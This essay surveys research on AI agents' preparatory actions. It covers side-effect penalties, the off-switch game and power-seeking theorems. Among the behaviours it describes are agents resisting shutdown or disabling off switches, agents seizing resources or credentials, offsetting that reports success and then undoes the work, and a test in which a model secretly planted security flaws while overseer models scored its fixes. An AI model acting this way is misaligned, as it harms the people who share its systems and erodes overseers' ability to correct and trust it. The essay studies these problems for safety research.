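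*SPECMEM* (2026) simulates the effects of running an agent's guessed tool calls early or making them wait. When the system ran every accepted guess immediately, it made 124 wrong calls with irreversible effects. When it held back every tool whose description declared such effects, it necessarily made none. About 214 harmless calls in each stream of 400 still ran early, but about 41 correct calls per stream had to wait. Running risky calls only when the system was confident enough reduced the harm but didn't eliminate it. Holding back all risky tools depends on accurate labels, though, and a tool that runs any command the agent types is hard to label because it can either list a folder's contents or delete them.

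Waiting can also do more harm than acting. Suppose the disk is filling up while the agent waits for its colleague, and there is a 50% chance that it will be full before the reply comes. A full disk would stop a shared database and take 2 hours of other people's time. The expected loss from waiting is then 60 minutes, compared with 24 minutes from deleting the caches straight away. The 3-minute check still makes sense, because it finishes long before the disk fills. Moving the folders to another disk, if there is one, would be better still.

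If the agent waits until the database stops, its colleagues lose the two hours. Doing nothing is still a tempting default because nobody can blame the agent for a deletion it didn't make.

### Where the rule can go wrong

The biggest practical problem is that nobody gives the agent these probabilities. In the cache example, deleting without checking is worthwhile if the chance of destroying someone's work is below about 4.1%, but I doubt many people could tell a 3% chance from a 6% chance by looking at a folder.

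 The decision to check first is much less sensitive to the number:

| Chance of destroying someone's work | Delete without checking | Check first, then decide |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | +17.2 | +16.5 |
| 1% | +14.8 | +16.4 |
| 3% | +5.2 | +16.0 |
| 5% | −4.4 | +15.6 |
| 10% | −28.4 | +14.6 |

Checking first is better than deleting without checking whenever the risk is above about 0.65%. An agent with only a vague idea of the risk can therefore still decide well, provided it has a reliable check that takes little effort.

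Estimates of p can be wrong too, especially on unusual days. In Arora and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 missed fewer than 0.1% of upcoming tasks when given worked examples of household routines. When the prompt mentioned something out of the ordinary, such as an urgent meeting, its success rate was 80% over 20 trials. Users are also most likely to cancel the tasks an agent has been preparing for on such days.

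Harms the agent doesn't know about are harder to deal with, because they count as zero in the calculation. An agent usually knows much more about its own task, and so about D and c, than about who else uses a folder, so its mistakes will tend to be acting when it shouldn't. The agent that deleted the old mirror in TechRadar's report had no reason to expect much harm if it didn't know that the folder contained links to live files. Talukder, Phillips and Stein could include the other robots' costs because they knew which tasks each robot might get and how likely each task was, but nobody has such a list for the people who share a server. One alternative is to penalize any change the task didn't call for, so that the agent doesn't have to work out who the change would harm.

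An agent isn't authorized to act just because the net value is positive, even if the calculation is correct. At a 3% risk, deleting without checking has a net value of +5.2 minutes, but the principal saves the time while the colleague bears the risk without having agreed to it.

The list of future tasks raises a similar problem. Dhakal, Talukder and Stein wrote theirs by hand, made every task equally likely, and drew the test tasks from the same list. The two 2024 papers also assume that the robot knows the task distribution during training, and both acknowledge that it may not match what people later ask for. An agent on a real computer has to guess which tasks will come. If it wrongly expects an export every night, it will keep clearing space for exports nobody wants. Its guess may even seem right if the user occasionally runs an export because everything is ready.

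The formula favors the state that makes the next task easiest. Even with a perfect forecast, it has no term for things people want to keep but aren't about to use. This did little damage in the simulations, where the robots mostly moved or washed objects. But if an agent could delete files and expected every coming task to need disk space, the formula would favor a nearly empty disk.

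## Side effects of preparation and how to measure them

A request such as "run tonight's export" specifies only the end result, a finished file in the destination folder. It doesn't cover the folders, processes and settings that the agent might change along the way. If deleting the backups frees 15 GB one second faster than moving them, an agent that ranks plans only by how soon the export finishes will delete them.

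Adding the missing instructions to the task does little to prevent side effects. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau et al., 2020) compares the difficulty to the frame problem, an old puzzle in AI about how to specify everything an action leaves unchanged. STRIPS planners could assume that an action changes nothing beyond its listed effects, but a designer who wants a careful agent has to list everything that should stay the same. Designers often add a penalty after seeing an agent break something, which doesn't help with damage nobody has seen yet.

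Several researchers have looked for a general penalty to replace such lists. They work in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to act by collecting numerical rewards. Many of their proposals fit one formula:

total reward = task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

The baseline state is the state used for comparison, such as the starting state. The deviation measure d measures how far the current state is from the baseline, and β sets how heavily that distance is penalized.

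Penalizing side effects is more flexible than banning irreversible actions. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent that has to make an omelette. A ban would stop it from breaking eggs, however much anyone wanted the omelette. With a penalty of the right size, the agent breaks the eggs because the omelette is worth more than the penalty, but it still walks around a vase in its path because the detour takes little extra effort.

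### Relative reachability

The simplest deviation measure checks whether the agent could still get back to the baseline state. A single irreversible step brings the penalty to its maximum, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is the same as for breaking one. If the task requires one irreversible step, the penalty gives the agent no reason to avoid others.

Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability instead, which measures how many situations the agent has put out of reach:

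d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here s is the current state, s′ is the baseline state, and the sum is over every state x in S, the set of all states. R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. It equals γⁿ if getting there takes n steps and 0 if x can't be reached. The measure penalizes only irreversible changes when γ equals 1, but it also adds a small penalty for changes that take time to reverse when γ is slightly below 1.

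Suppose a disk holds three old folders, and the agent can delete them but can't bring them back. Each folder is either there or gone, so the disk has eight possible states, and the agent can reach all of them at the start. After it deletes one folder, it can reach only the four states in which that folder is gone. With γ equal to 1 and the original disk as the baseline, the penalty is 4/8, or 0.5. Deleting a second folder raises the penalty to 0.75 and deleting the third raises it to 0.875, whereas the simpler measure would give 1 in every case.

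Box, one of the test environments, contains such a preparatory action. A box blocks the agent's way to a goal, so the agent has to push it. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box down into a corner, where it can't be moved again. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes it to the right and could still move it later. Even the push to the right isn't fully reversible, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box after pushing it back. An agent with the simpler penalty therefore receives the maximum penalty on either route and takes the shorter one. With relative reachability, the agent took the longer route.

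Relative reachability penalizes a preparatory step even when the step is necessary. An agent that has to move a box to reach its goal incurs a penalty for moving it, but does so anyway because the reward for reaching the goal is larger. The size of the penalty affects which way the agent moves the box. If β, the weight on the penalty, is too high, the agent leaves the box alone and never reaches the goal.

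The measure also treats every state as equally valuable, so deleting a folder of junk gets the same penalty of 0.5 as deleting the only copy of someone's notes. Krakovna and colleagues suggested giving states different weights, perhaps learned from human feedback, but did not test this. No one can calculate the exact measure for a real disk, because even 300 files, each either present or deleted, have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states.

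### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, look at tasks rather than states. The designer gives the agent some auxiliary tasks that it never has to carry out. Before each action, the agent estimates how much the action would change its ability to do them. The method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), uses three formulas:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

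scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, nothing)

adjusted reward = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

R(s, a) is the ordinary task reward for taking action a in state s, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Qᵢ(s, a) is the reward the agent could expect on auxiliary task i if it took action a now and then did its best at that task. The baseline is doing nothing for this one step, which researchers call stepwise inaction.

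Suppose the agent needs space for the export and has three auxiliary tasks, each worth 1 if the agent does nothing. Deleting a folder makes one of them impossible. Moving the folder to another disk only slows that task slightly, which lowers its value by 0.05. Either action brings the export closer, so each has a task gain of 0.2, and λ is 1.

| Action | Task gain | Penalty ÷ scale | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
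| Delete the folder | 0.2 | 1 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.333 | −0.13 |
| Move the folder | 0.2 | 0.05 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.017 | +0.18 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent moves the folder. Without another disk, it would do nothing and the export would fail, because deletion scores above zero only when λ is below 0.6. At a λ of 0.5, deletion scores +0.03 and moving scores +0.19, so the agent still moves the folder if it can. When two methods serve the task equally well, even a small weight is enough to make the agent choose the less drastic one. The exact weight matters when the drastic method is the only one available.

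AUP also penalizes increases in ability. Suppose the agent instead obtains administrator rights, which raise the value of two auxiliary tasks by 0.4 each. The penalty is 0.8 ÷ 3, or about 0.27, and the score for the same task gain is −0.07. A measure that counts only losses, such as relative reachability, would assign no penalty. Turner and colleagues count gains because of a different case, in which an agent hides from its designers because it expects them to shut it down. Hiding leaves it able to do more than it could after a shutdown, and a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage that.

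But renewing the export's expired credential also increases what the agent can do, so it draws the same kind of penalty even when the principal asked for the renewal. Krakovna and colleagues warn that penalizing gains can hinder changes people want.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grid environments, including one where the agent could push a crate into a corner and one where it could disable its own off switch. The auxiliary tasks were random and unrelated to crates or switches. AUP with a perfect model of the environment produced the best outcome in all five environments, compared with three for relative reachability and two for an agent with no penalty. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also succeed in all five if it used their baseline and penalized gains as well as losses.

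Five random tasks were enough to get careful behaviour, which suggests that the ability to do one task overlaps heavily with the ability to do others. Such overlap is more plausible in a small grid than on a company's server, where a handful of auxiliary tasks might have nothing to do with the June backup. In that case, the agent would incur no penalty for deleting it.

### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

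In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues start from the reason side effects matter, which is that somebody may want another task done in the same place afterwards. The agent gets a bonus for still being able to do such tasks:

bonus(s) = β × D(s) × Σ F(i) × Vᵢ(s)

F(i) is the probability of future task i, in which the agent must reach one particular state. Vᵢ(s) is the expected value of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps the agent would need to reach that state from s. D(s) is 1 if the current task has ended and 1 − γ if it hasn't.

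This is close to anticipatory planning, except that every possible state is an equally likely future goal, whereas anticipatory planning draws its tasks from a list of likely requests. An agent that deletes the June backup can therefore no longer achieve any goal in which that backup still exists. This removes most of the incentive to leave the disk nearly empty.

Krakovna and colleagues set β as high as they could while still letting the agent complete its current task. The agent therefore always takes the preparatory steps that the task requires, and the bonus affects only how it carries them out.

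### Why keeping options open leads to interference

Others can close off options too. Suppose a colleague has scheduled a clean-up job that will delete an old folder at midnight. Before midnight, the agent can either keep the folder on the disk or delete it. Afterwards, only a disk without the folder is possible. The agent earns its bonus for what it can still do, so it loses part of that bonus when the job runs.

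Krakovna and colleagues analyze a two-state example with the same structure. If both future goals are equally likely and γ is 0.99, letting the job run is worth 0.5 and stopping it is worth 0.995, leaving out the factors and terms common to both. Letting it run would be better only if the goal without the folder were more than 100 times as likely as the goal with it. The agent therefore has a reason to disable its colleague's job in the afternoon, even though its own task doesn't involve the folder.

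Krakovna and colleagues define interference as departing from the default course of action for any purpose other than the current task. In their Sushi environment, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Eating the sushi would make every future task that involves it impossible, so the agent with the plain bonus for keeping future tasks possible took the dish off the belt on its way to the goal. Penalties that use the starting state as their baseline can also cause interference, because they count any change from that state, including changes other people make.

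The 2020 paper removes the incentive with a baseline policy, meaning a default way of behaving, such as doing nothing. While the agent works, a simulation follows the baseline policy from the same starting point for the same number of steps and arrives at a reference state s′. For each future task, an imaginary second agent then sets out from s′. The real agent gets credit only when both have reached the goal, so the slower one sets the value:

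Vᵢ(s, s′) = γ^max(N(s), N(s′))

In the clean-up example, the folder is gone in the reference state because the job runs if the agent does nothing. The second agent can never restore it, so the goal that requires the folder adds no reward, whatever the real agent does. Stopping the job is now worth 0.495, and letting it run is worth 0.5.

The general proof applies to deterministic environments, where each action has exactly one outcome. The larger of N(s) and N(s′) is never less than N(s′), and γ is below 1, so the agent's value for a future task cannot exceed γ^N(s′). An agent that follows the baseline policy is always in the reference state and gets exactly that value. This holds for every future task at every moment, so when the current task offers no reward, no other policy gets a bigger bonus. In this setting, the bonus creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

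The table shows how often each agent interfered or caused a side effect per episode. In the last two environments, the agent collects two or three coins while boxes block its way. In the bottom rows, a neural network estimates the bonus.

| Agent | Sushi (interference) | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Bonus for reversibility only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
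| Future tasks, no baseline policy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks with baseline policy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Neural network, no baseline policy | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Neural network with baseline policy | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact method worked in every environment small enough for it, but it needed too much memory to handle three boxes and three coins. The network could handle that case, but with about one side effect per episode.

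### When events are random

The proof fails if chance affects outcomes. Suppose the colleague's job deletes the folder on only 10% of nights, and the simulated night is random independently of the real one. If the agent does nothing, the folder has a 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, chance of surviving both the real and the simulated night. If the agent disables the job, the folder always survives the real night, and its chance of surviving both rises to 90%. The agent again gains by interfering, because it can get credit for tasks involving the folder only if the folder survives both nights.

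The comparison should assume the same chance events on both sides. The reference state should lack the folder only on nights when the job was going to delete it, so that on other nights the agent loses credit if it deletes the folder itself. Krakovna and colleagues suggest fixing the random seed, the number a simulator uses to generate chance events. They also say it's unclear how to do this outside a simulation, and an agent on a shared server can't rerun the evening with the same people making the same decisions.

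"Doing nothing" can be hard to define. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing means a crash. If each step is compared with a crash, the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. A software agent halfway through moving a database has the same problem, since stopping might lose more data than any careless step would.

### Offsetting

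A baseline in which the agent never acts creates another bad incentive. In an environment with a vase on a conveyor belt, the agent earns a reward for taking the vase off before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so an intact vase counts as a deviation and the agent keeps incurring a penalty. Under several such penalties, the agent took the vase off, collected its reward, and put the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. An agent asked to save a folder from the midnight clean-up could likewise move the folder, report success, and then put it back.

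The stepwise inaction baseline prevents this by comparing each action only with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalized once for moving the vase and gains nothing by putting it back. The vase stayed safe under every penalty that Krakovna and colleagues tried with this baseline in 2018.

The agent then has no reason to undo its own side effects either. In an example from the 2020 paper, an agent opens its front door to go to the store, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. Once the door is open, the default outcome is an open door and a broken vase, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. The usual remedy is to simulate each action's consequences, but this penalizes the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. An agent that pauses a backup job to make room for the export would likewise have no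 incentive to restart the backup.

Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommended in 2020 that the comparison start from the beginning of the task, which gives the agent a reason to close the door but allows harmful offsetting again. They rely on the task reward to prevent this. If the agent earns its reward for as long as the vase is safe, rather than for lifting it, it has no incentive to put the vase back. This approach is sensible, but it requires a more careful task description than people usually write. For example, a user who writes "Run tonight's export" hasn't specified that the file should still be there tomorrow.

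### Counting other people's abilities

All these measures are based on what the agent itself can still do. Suppose an agent changes a shared password and remembers the new one. It can still do everything it could before, including changing the password back, so the penalty is close to zero even though its colleagues can't log in.

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, object to earlier work on these grounds and propose that an agent should count the welfare and future abilities of others. In their basic version, the agent receives extra reward when it finishes its task in state s′:

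extra reward = γ × α₂ × Σ P(V) × V(s′)

V(s′) is how well someone else can expect to do starting from state s′. Because it is uncertain who will come next and what they will want, the agent averages over the possibilities, weighting each by its probability P(V). The "caring coefficient" α₂ sets how much others count, and α₁ sets how much the agent's own reward counts.

One experiment comes close to the password case. Two agents each need to build a box in a factory, and there is only one key. The first agent can walk off with the key and lose none of its own reward. Both work at the same time, so the first agent's reward includes a share of whatever the second earns along the way, weighted by α₂. With α₁ fixed at 1, the results were:

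| Weight on the other agent (α₂) | First agent | Second agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the second agent 90, so it will return the key if it gives the second agent's points any weight above 1/90. With a weight above 1, the first agent waits and lets the second go first, which leaves the total unchanged.

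Giving too much weight to one person can make the agent interfere with others again. In another scenario, the shortest path to an exit crosses someone's garden. With a weight of 1 on the owner, the agent walks around the garden. With a weight of 10, it builds a fence at a cost of 50, which forces a third agent to take the longer way too. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also describe a version that penalizes making others worse off than they were at the start but gives no credit for making them better off.

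Determining the values is harder. The paper assumes that the agent has a probability distribution over what others want, but doesn't specify how to get one. It also has no general method for comparing people's gains when they are on different scales.

### A penalty for language-model agents

These experiments used small grids. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues report that Turner and others later got good results with AUP in SafeLife, a more complicated simulated world, using a single learned auxiliary reward. A language-model agent poses a different difficulty because it has no table of Q-values for calculating the penalty.

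Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the form of AUP's penalty but replace the Q-values with scores from other models, which they call overseers. Out of several candidate actions, the system chooses the one with the highest value of

U(s, a) − λ × Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

U is the main agent's rating of the action, qᵢ is the score from overseer i, and a₀ is a cautious baseline action, such as deferring to a person. The formula also penalizes actions that the overseers score above the baseline, because it uses absolute differences.

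In AUP, the designer has to choose λ and hope it is right. Overman and Bayati adjust it after every action:

new λ = old λ + η × (ℓ − α)

Here α is the violation rate the user will accept, η sets the size of the adjustments, and ℓ is 1 if the action was a violation and 0 otherwise. With α at 5% and η at 0.3, each violation raises λ by 0.285 and each safe action lowers it by 0.015. So 19 safe actions cancel one violation, which works out to one violation in 20 actions, or 5%.

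Overman and Bayati prove that after T actions the average violation rate is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1) / T

where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ̄ is a weight high enough to make the system always choose the baseline. The bound holds even if an adversary picks the situations. If λ̄ − λ₀ were 3, for example, the guarantee after 300 actions would be 8.7% for a target of 5%, and it would keep approaching 5% from there. The proof assumes that the baseline action is always safe, that the overseers' scores always separate it from the alternatives at least slightly, and that the system learns after each action whether it was a violation.

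The researchers tested the method on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues with tests that check each fix. For every issue, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three fixes, with large, medium and small step budgets. The small-budget fix served as the baseline. Half the time, on average, the model had secret instructions to hide a security flaw in the large-budget fix. Ten calls to a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each fix, and each call could see only four random files from the project.

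| Method | Fixes with a planted flaw | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the small-budget fix | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Target 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| Target 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The violation rate stayed close to the target or below it, but the overseers don't seem to have contributed much. Choosing the large-budget fix for a random 9% of issues and the small-budget fix for the rest would also have produced 5% flawed fixes on average, and would have solved about 13.5% of issues, compared with 14.3% for the calibrated system. By the same calculation, the calibrated system's advantage at the other targets was between 0.3 and 1.2 percentage points, or one to four issues out of 300.

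The calibrated system does have the advantage of not requiring anyone to know beforehand how often the agent will misbehave. In a separate test, the share of sabotaged large-budget fixes rose from 20% to 80% partway through. With a 5% target, the calibrated system's violation rate during that stretch was 6.1%, compared with 18.2% for a system that adjusted a majority vote of the overseers.

Overman and Bayati also used text adventure games in which players can lie, steal or hurt people to get ahead. In one game, a 15% target reduced the violation rate from 21.5% to 12.7% with no loss of reward. In another, a 10% target reduced it from 30.0% to 8.2%, but the reward fell by about a quarter.

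They compared the method directly with a fixed-weight version of AUP only in a grid world, where the agent had to avoid harming animals that were common in summer and rare in winter. In one 70-step run per season, the calibrated agent did less harm in summer (61 versus 88) and more in winter (55 versus 33). The totals are nearly equal (116 versus 121), so the calibrated agent's main gain in those runs was spending less time standing still.

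Prompt feedback is the hardest requirement to meet for preparatory actions. The guarantee weakens only slightly if losses come to light within a known maximum delay, but a deleted folder may go unnoticed until somebody needs it months later. A violation rate also counts every violation equally unless the designer grades them by severity. A 5% target, which allows one violation in every 20 actions, would be acceptable for untidy temporary folders but not for deleted folders of live notes. Overman and Bayati also say the method isn't well suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

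## Preparations that serve almost any goal

So far, each preparation has served a step the agent knew about or could at least list. Some conditions help with almost any step. An agent that has finished tonight's export and doesn't know its next assignment can still expect to need disk space and access to other systems. It also has to be running when the assignment arrives. If it secures these things now, it is preparing speculatively.

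Under the rule for a single preparatory step, p × q × D > c + h, such a preparation can look worthwhile because p is higher when more tasks might need it. Suppose an agent expects ten more tasks, and each has an independent 10% chance of needing a login for a second server. For any one task, p is only 0.1, but the chance that at least one of the ten needs the login is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The more widely useful a condition is, the less the agent has to know about its future tasks to justify preparing it.

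*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues on similar grounds that AI systems with harmless goals can still behave harmfully. It predicts that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present "unless explicitly counteracted". These include protecting themselves, protecting their goals from modification, and acquiring resources. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) uses a chess robot to argue that systems will protect themselves. A robot whose goal is to play good chess has a reason to stay on, because it can't play while it is off.

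*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues for the sake of something else. According to the thesis, some instrumental goals raise the chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom discusses five: survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. He dislikes calling these goals "drives" because the word suggests an urge. Filing a tax return to avoid trouble, for example, is an instrumental goal that nobody would call a drive.

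The thesis is both a claim about what is useful and a prediction about what agents will do, and Bostrom attaches several conditions to the prediction. An agent with reliable expert advice may not need more knowledge of its own. An agent that can't easily get resources, or that has equally strong competitors, may find that acquiring more isn't worth it. An agent might even change its final goals, for instance to convince others that it will keep a promise.

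A modest goal doesn't by itself prevent the problem. Bostrom imagines an agent that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. It could make them, count them again, and then gather resources for more checks, since each check makes success slightly more certain. It would keep checking only if doing so had no drawback that mattered to it and no other action had a higher expected value. Likewise, an agent might keep verifying a finished export, but even a small charge for computing time would eventually stop it.

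### When taking resources is optimal

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned the argument about resources into a mathematical model. They divide the universe into regions. At every step, the agent chooses an action for each region and shares out its resources among them. Some actions need resources, and some produce them. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it gives to the final state of each region:

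U(s) = Σ Uᵢ(sᵢ)

The agent always follows a strategy with the highest possible total utility. It is indifferent to region i if Uᵢ is the same whatever happens there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares work out when the agent would take resources from a region it is indifferent to. They use the term "cheap lunch" for a series of actions in a region that returns all the resources it uses and produces more.

| Theorem | Conditions | Result |
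|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent is indifferent to the region, and some optimal strategy leaves enough resources free for a cheap lunch there | At least one optimal strategy takes resources from the region |
| 2 | The agent is indifferent to the region, and a cheap lunch there would pay for a better outcome elsewhere than the agent could otherwise reach | Every optimal strategy takes resources from the region |
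| 3 | As in theorem 2, but the agent cares about the region by at most Δ, and the improvement elsewhere is greater than Δ | Every optimal strategy takes resources from the region |

Suppose the best outcome elsewhere is worth 10 without the region's resources and 14 with them. If the region's own state can make a difference of at most 3 to the agent, every optimal strategy takes the resources. If it can make a difference of 5, theorem 3 doesn't apply, and the agent might or might not take them.

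Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy universe made of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or use one unit to flip a bit. In a universe with two regions of four bits each, suppose the agent is indifferent to the first region and gets one point for each bit in the second that ends up as 1. All four bits in the second region start at 0. If the agent leaves the first region alone, it has to burn two bits of the second to flip the other two, and it scores 2. If it burns the whole first region, it can flip all four bits in the second and score 4.

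Even an agent given some concern for the first region doesn't leave it alone. Depending on the weights, it sets the bits there to 1 or burns them, and people living there might want neither. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the same model to answer the objection that intelligent agents would find it better to cooperate. In the model, the agent trades with others only as long as it gains more by trading than by taking.

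These results depend on strong assumptions. The model assumes that the agent always finds the best strategy, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares say amounts to being more or less omniscient. It also places the agent outside the universe it acts on, so it can represent self-preservation only crudely. Finally, it assumes that extra resources never harm the agent, because it can leave them unused, but on a real server storage costs money and a spare credential can leak. Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe the theorems as mathematically easy, and expect anyone who already accepts Omohundro's reasoning to find them trivial. The theorems add a precise list of the conditions under which that reasoning holds.

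### When keeping options open is optimal

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, studied options rather than resources. (Turner also led the work on attainable utility preservation, which penalizes gains in ability.) They use Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between a finite set of states and collects a reward in each. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the most reward in the long run, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

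POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in state s, and V*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward the agent would collect by starting in s and following an optimal policy. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it starts, and the factor in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. One action is more power-seeking than another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER.

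A small decision graph shows how this works. An agent that has finished the export can either shut down for good or stay on and then choose permanently between job A and job B. Suppose the rewards for the three final states are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. Shutting down leads to one outcome, with an average reward of 1/2, so its POWER is 1/2. Staying on lets the agent pick the better of two jobs, and the larger of two such numbers averages 2/3, so its POWER is 2/3. With n jobs, the POWER of staying on would be n/(n + 1).

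The result about optimal policies comes from counting. Suppose the agent maximizes only its long-run average reward, so any reward it gets before settling in a final state doesn't matter. The table shows every way to give the three final states rewards of 1, 2 and 3.

| Shut down | Job A | Job B | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shut down |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shut down |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on |
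| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on |

Staying on is best in four of the six cases, and this would be true for any three different rewards. Turner and colleagues mean something like this when they write that "most" reward functions make it optimal to seek power. Their proof requires a symmetry in the environment, meaning that the options after one choice must contain a relabelled copy of the options after the other. Here, "shut down" corresponds to job A, and job B is the extra option. Turner and colleagues note that such symmetries are common where an agent can be shut down or destroyed, because an agent that has been shut down can usually only remain in one state.

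The tendency to keep options open also depends on the agent looking ahead. For example, if all states draw their rewards from the same distribution and the agent cares only about the next step, the choice that leaves more options is no more likely to be best than the alternative. The tendency depends on the reward functions too. If the agent is rewarded only for being shut down, the shutdown state has the most POWER, and an optimal agent goes straight there.

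The count also depends on how finely the states are divided. Suppose the agent can shut down with its log files either kept or deleted, and reward functions can value the two outcomes differently. Shutting down and staying on then each lead to two final states, and staying on is best for only half of the reward functions. The theorem doesn't specify which differences count, so whoever builds the model has to decide.

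The 2019 theorems concern optimal policies, and Turner and colleagues left extending them to the policies that real systems learn to future work. Turner takes up that extension in a chapter of his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

### From useful to likely

Critics accept much of the mathematics but question what it predicts. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow notes that Bostrom urges humility about a superintelligent agent's ends but not about its means. In his work on instrumental divergence, Gallow therefore imagines an agent, Sia, whose basic desires we know nothing about.

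Predicting what Sia would do is harder than it seems. Suppose Sia can copy a colleague's credential or leave it alone, and nothing else will ever depend on the choice. If all desires are equally likely, Sia is as likely to want to leave the credential alone as to copy it. Calling the credential a resource doesn't change this, because a resource is useful only if it opens up further choices. If copying the credential does open up further choices, the counting argument applies, but it only makes copying more likely (two to one, in the graph above), not nearly certain.

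One reply is that people don't give agents random goals. Almost every task they assign to a computer needs storage, access and running time, so these are useful for most goals an agent will have. I find this a better argument than counting reward functions, although it depends on which tasks people choose. People also set limits, such as a budget or a deadline, and most of them care how the agent gets what it needs.

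*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the theorem of Turner and colleagues does not support "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit", the further claim that pursuing useful instrumental goals would lead to disaster. In the graph, the agent gains power by keeping two jobs open, and nobody loses anything. An argument for catastrophe would also have to show that the agent could gain much more power, that it could do so only at other people's expense, and that it would pursue power to that extent.

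Turner and colleagues aimed to show that a tendency to seek power can arise without human-like instincts, and they make no claim about when large-scale power-seeking might become plausible. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model goes further because it includes an agent whose resources come from a region that others may need, but it assumes the agent is strong enough to take them.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) sees some truth in the idea that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but argues that the formal results predict behaviour better when agents have a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. Bostrom similarly holds that the case for unlimited acquisition is strongest for an agent with advanced technology and no serious rivals. An agent on a company server is far from that position. A second login might help it with a few tasks and be useless for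 the rest, so the effort and risk of getting the login matter much more.

### The coffee robot and the off-switch game

The computer scientist Stuart Russell sums up the argument for self-preservation as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, quotes this line in reply to the claim that a machine would resist being switched off only if somebody had programmed it to value its own survival. A robot whose only goal is to deliver coffee has a reason to stay on even without that value, because it can't deliver the coffee if it is switched off.

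The off-switch game is a simple model of how a different goal could remove this incentive. A robot's goal is to do what is best for a human, and it is considering an action worth U to that human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first.

| Robot's choice | Result if the human approves | Result if the human switches it off |
|---|---|---|
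| Propose the action and wait | U | 0 |
| Act at once, bypassing the switch | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the robot is considering whether to delete a folder. There is an 80% chance that the folder is junk and deleting it is worth +10, and a 20% chance that somebody needs it and deleting it is worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20, or 4. If the robot waits, a human who judges correctly will approve the good deletion and stop the bad one. Waiting is therefore worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0, or 8, so the robot gains 4 by leaving the switch alone.

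Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. As with checking the cache folders before deleting them, the robot learns something from the human's decision, and having more information can't make a good decision-maker worse off. If the robot treats the human's use of the switch as random, it learns nothing from the decision, and waiting is never the better choice.

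People make mistakes, however. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the deletion is good or bad, the value of waiting becomes:

0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.2 × e × 20 = 8 − 12e

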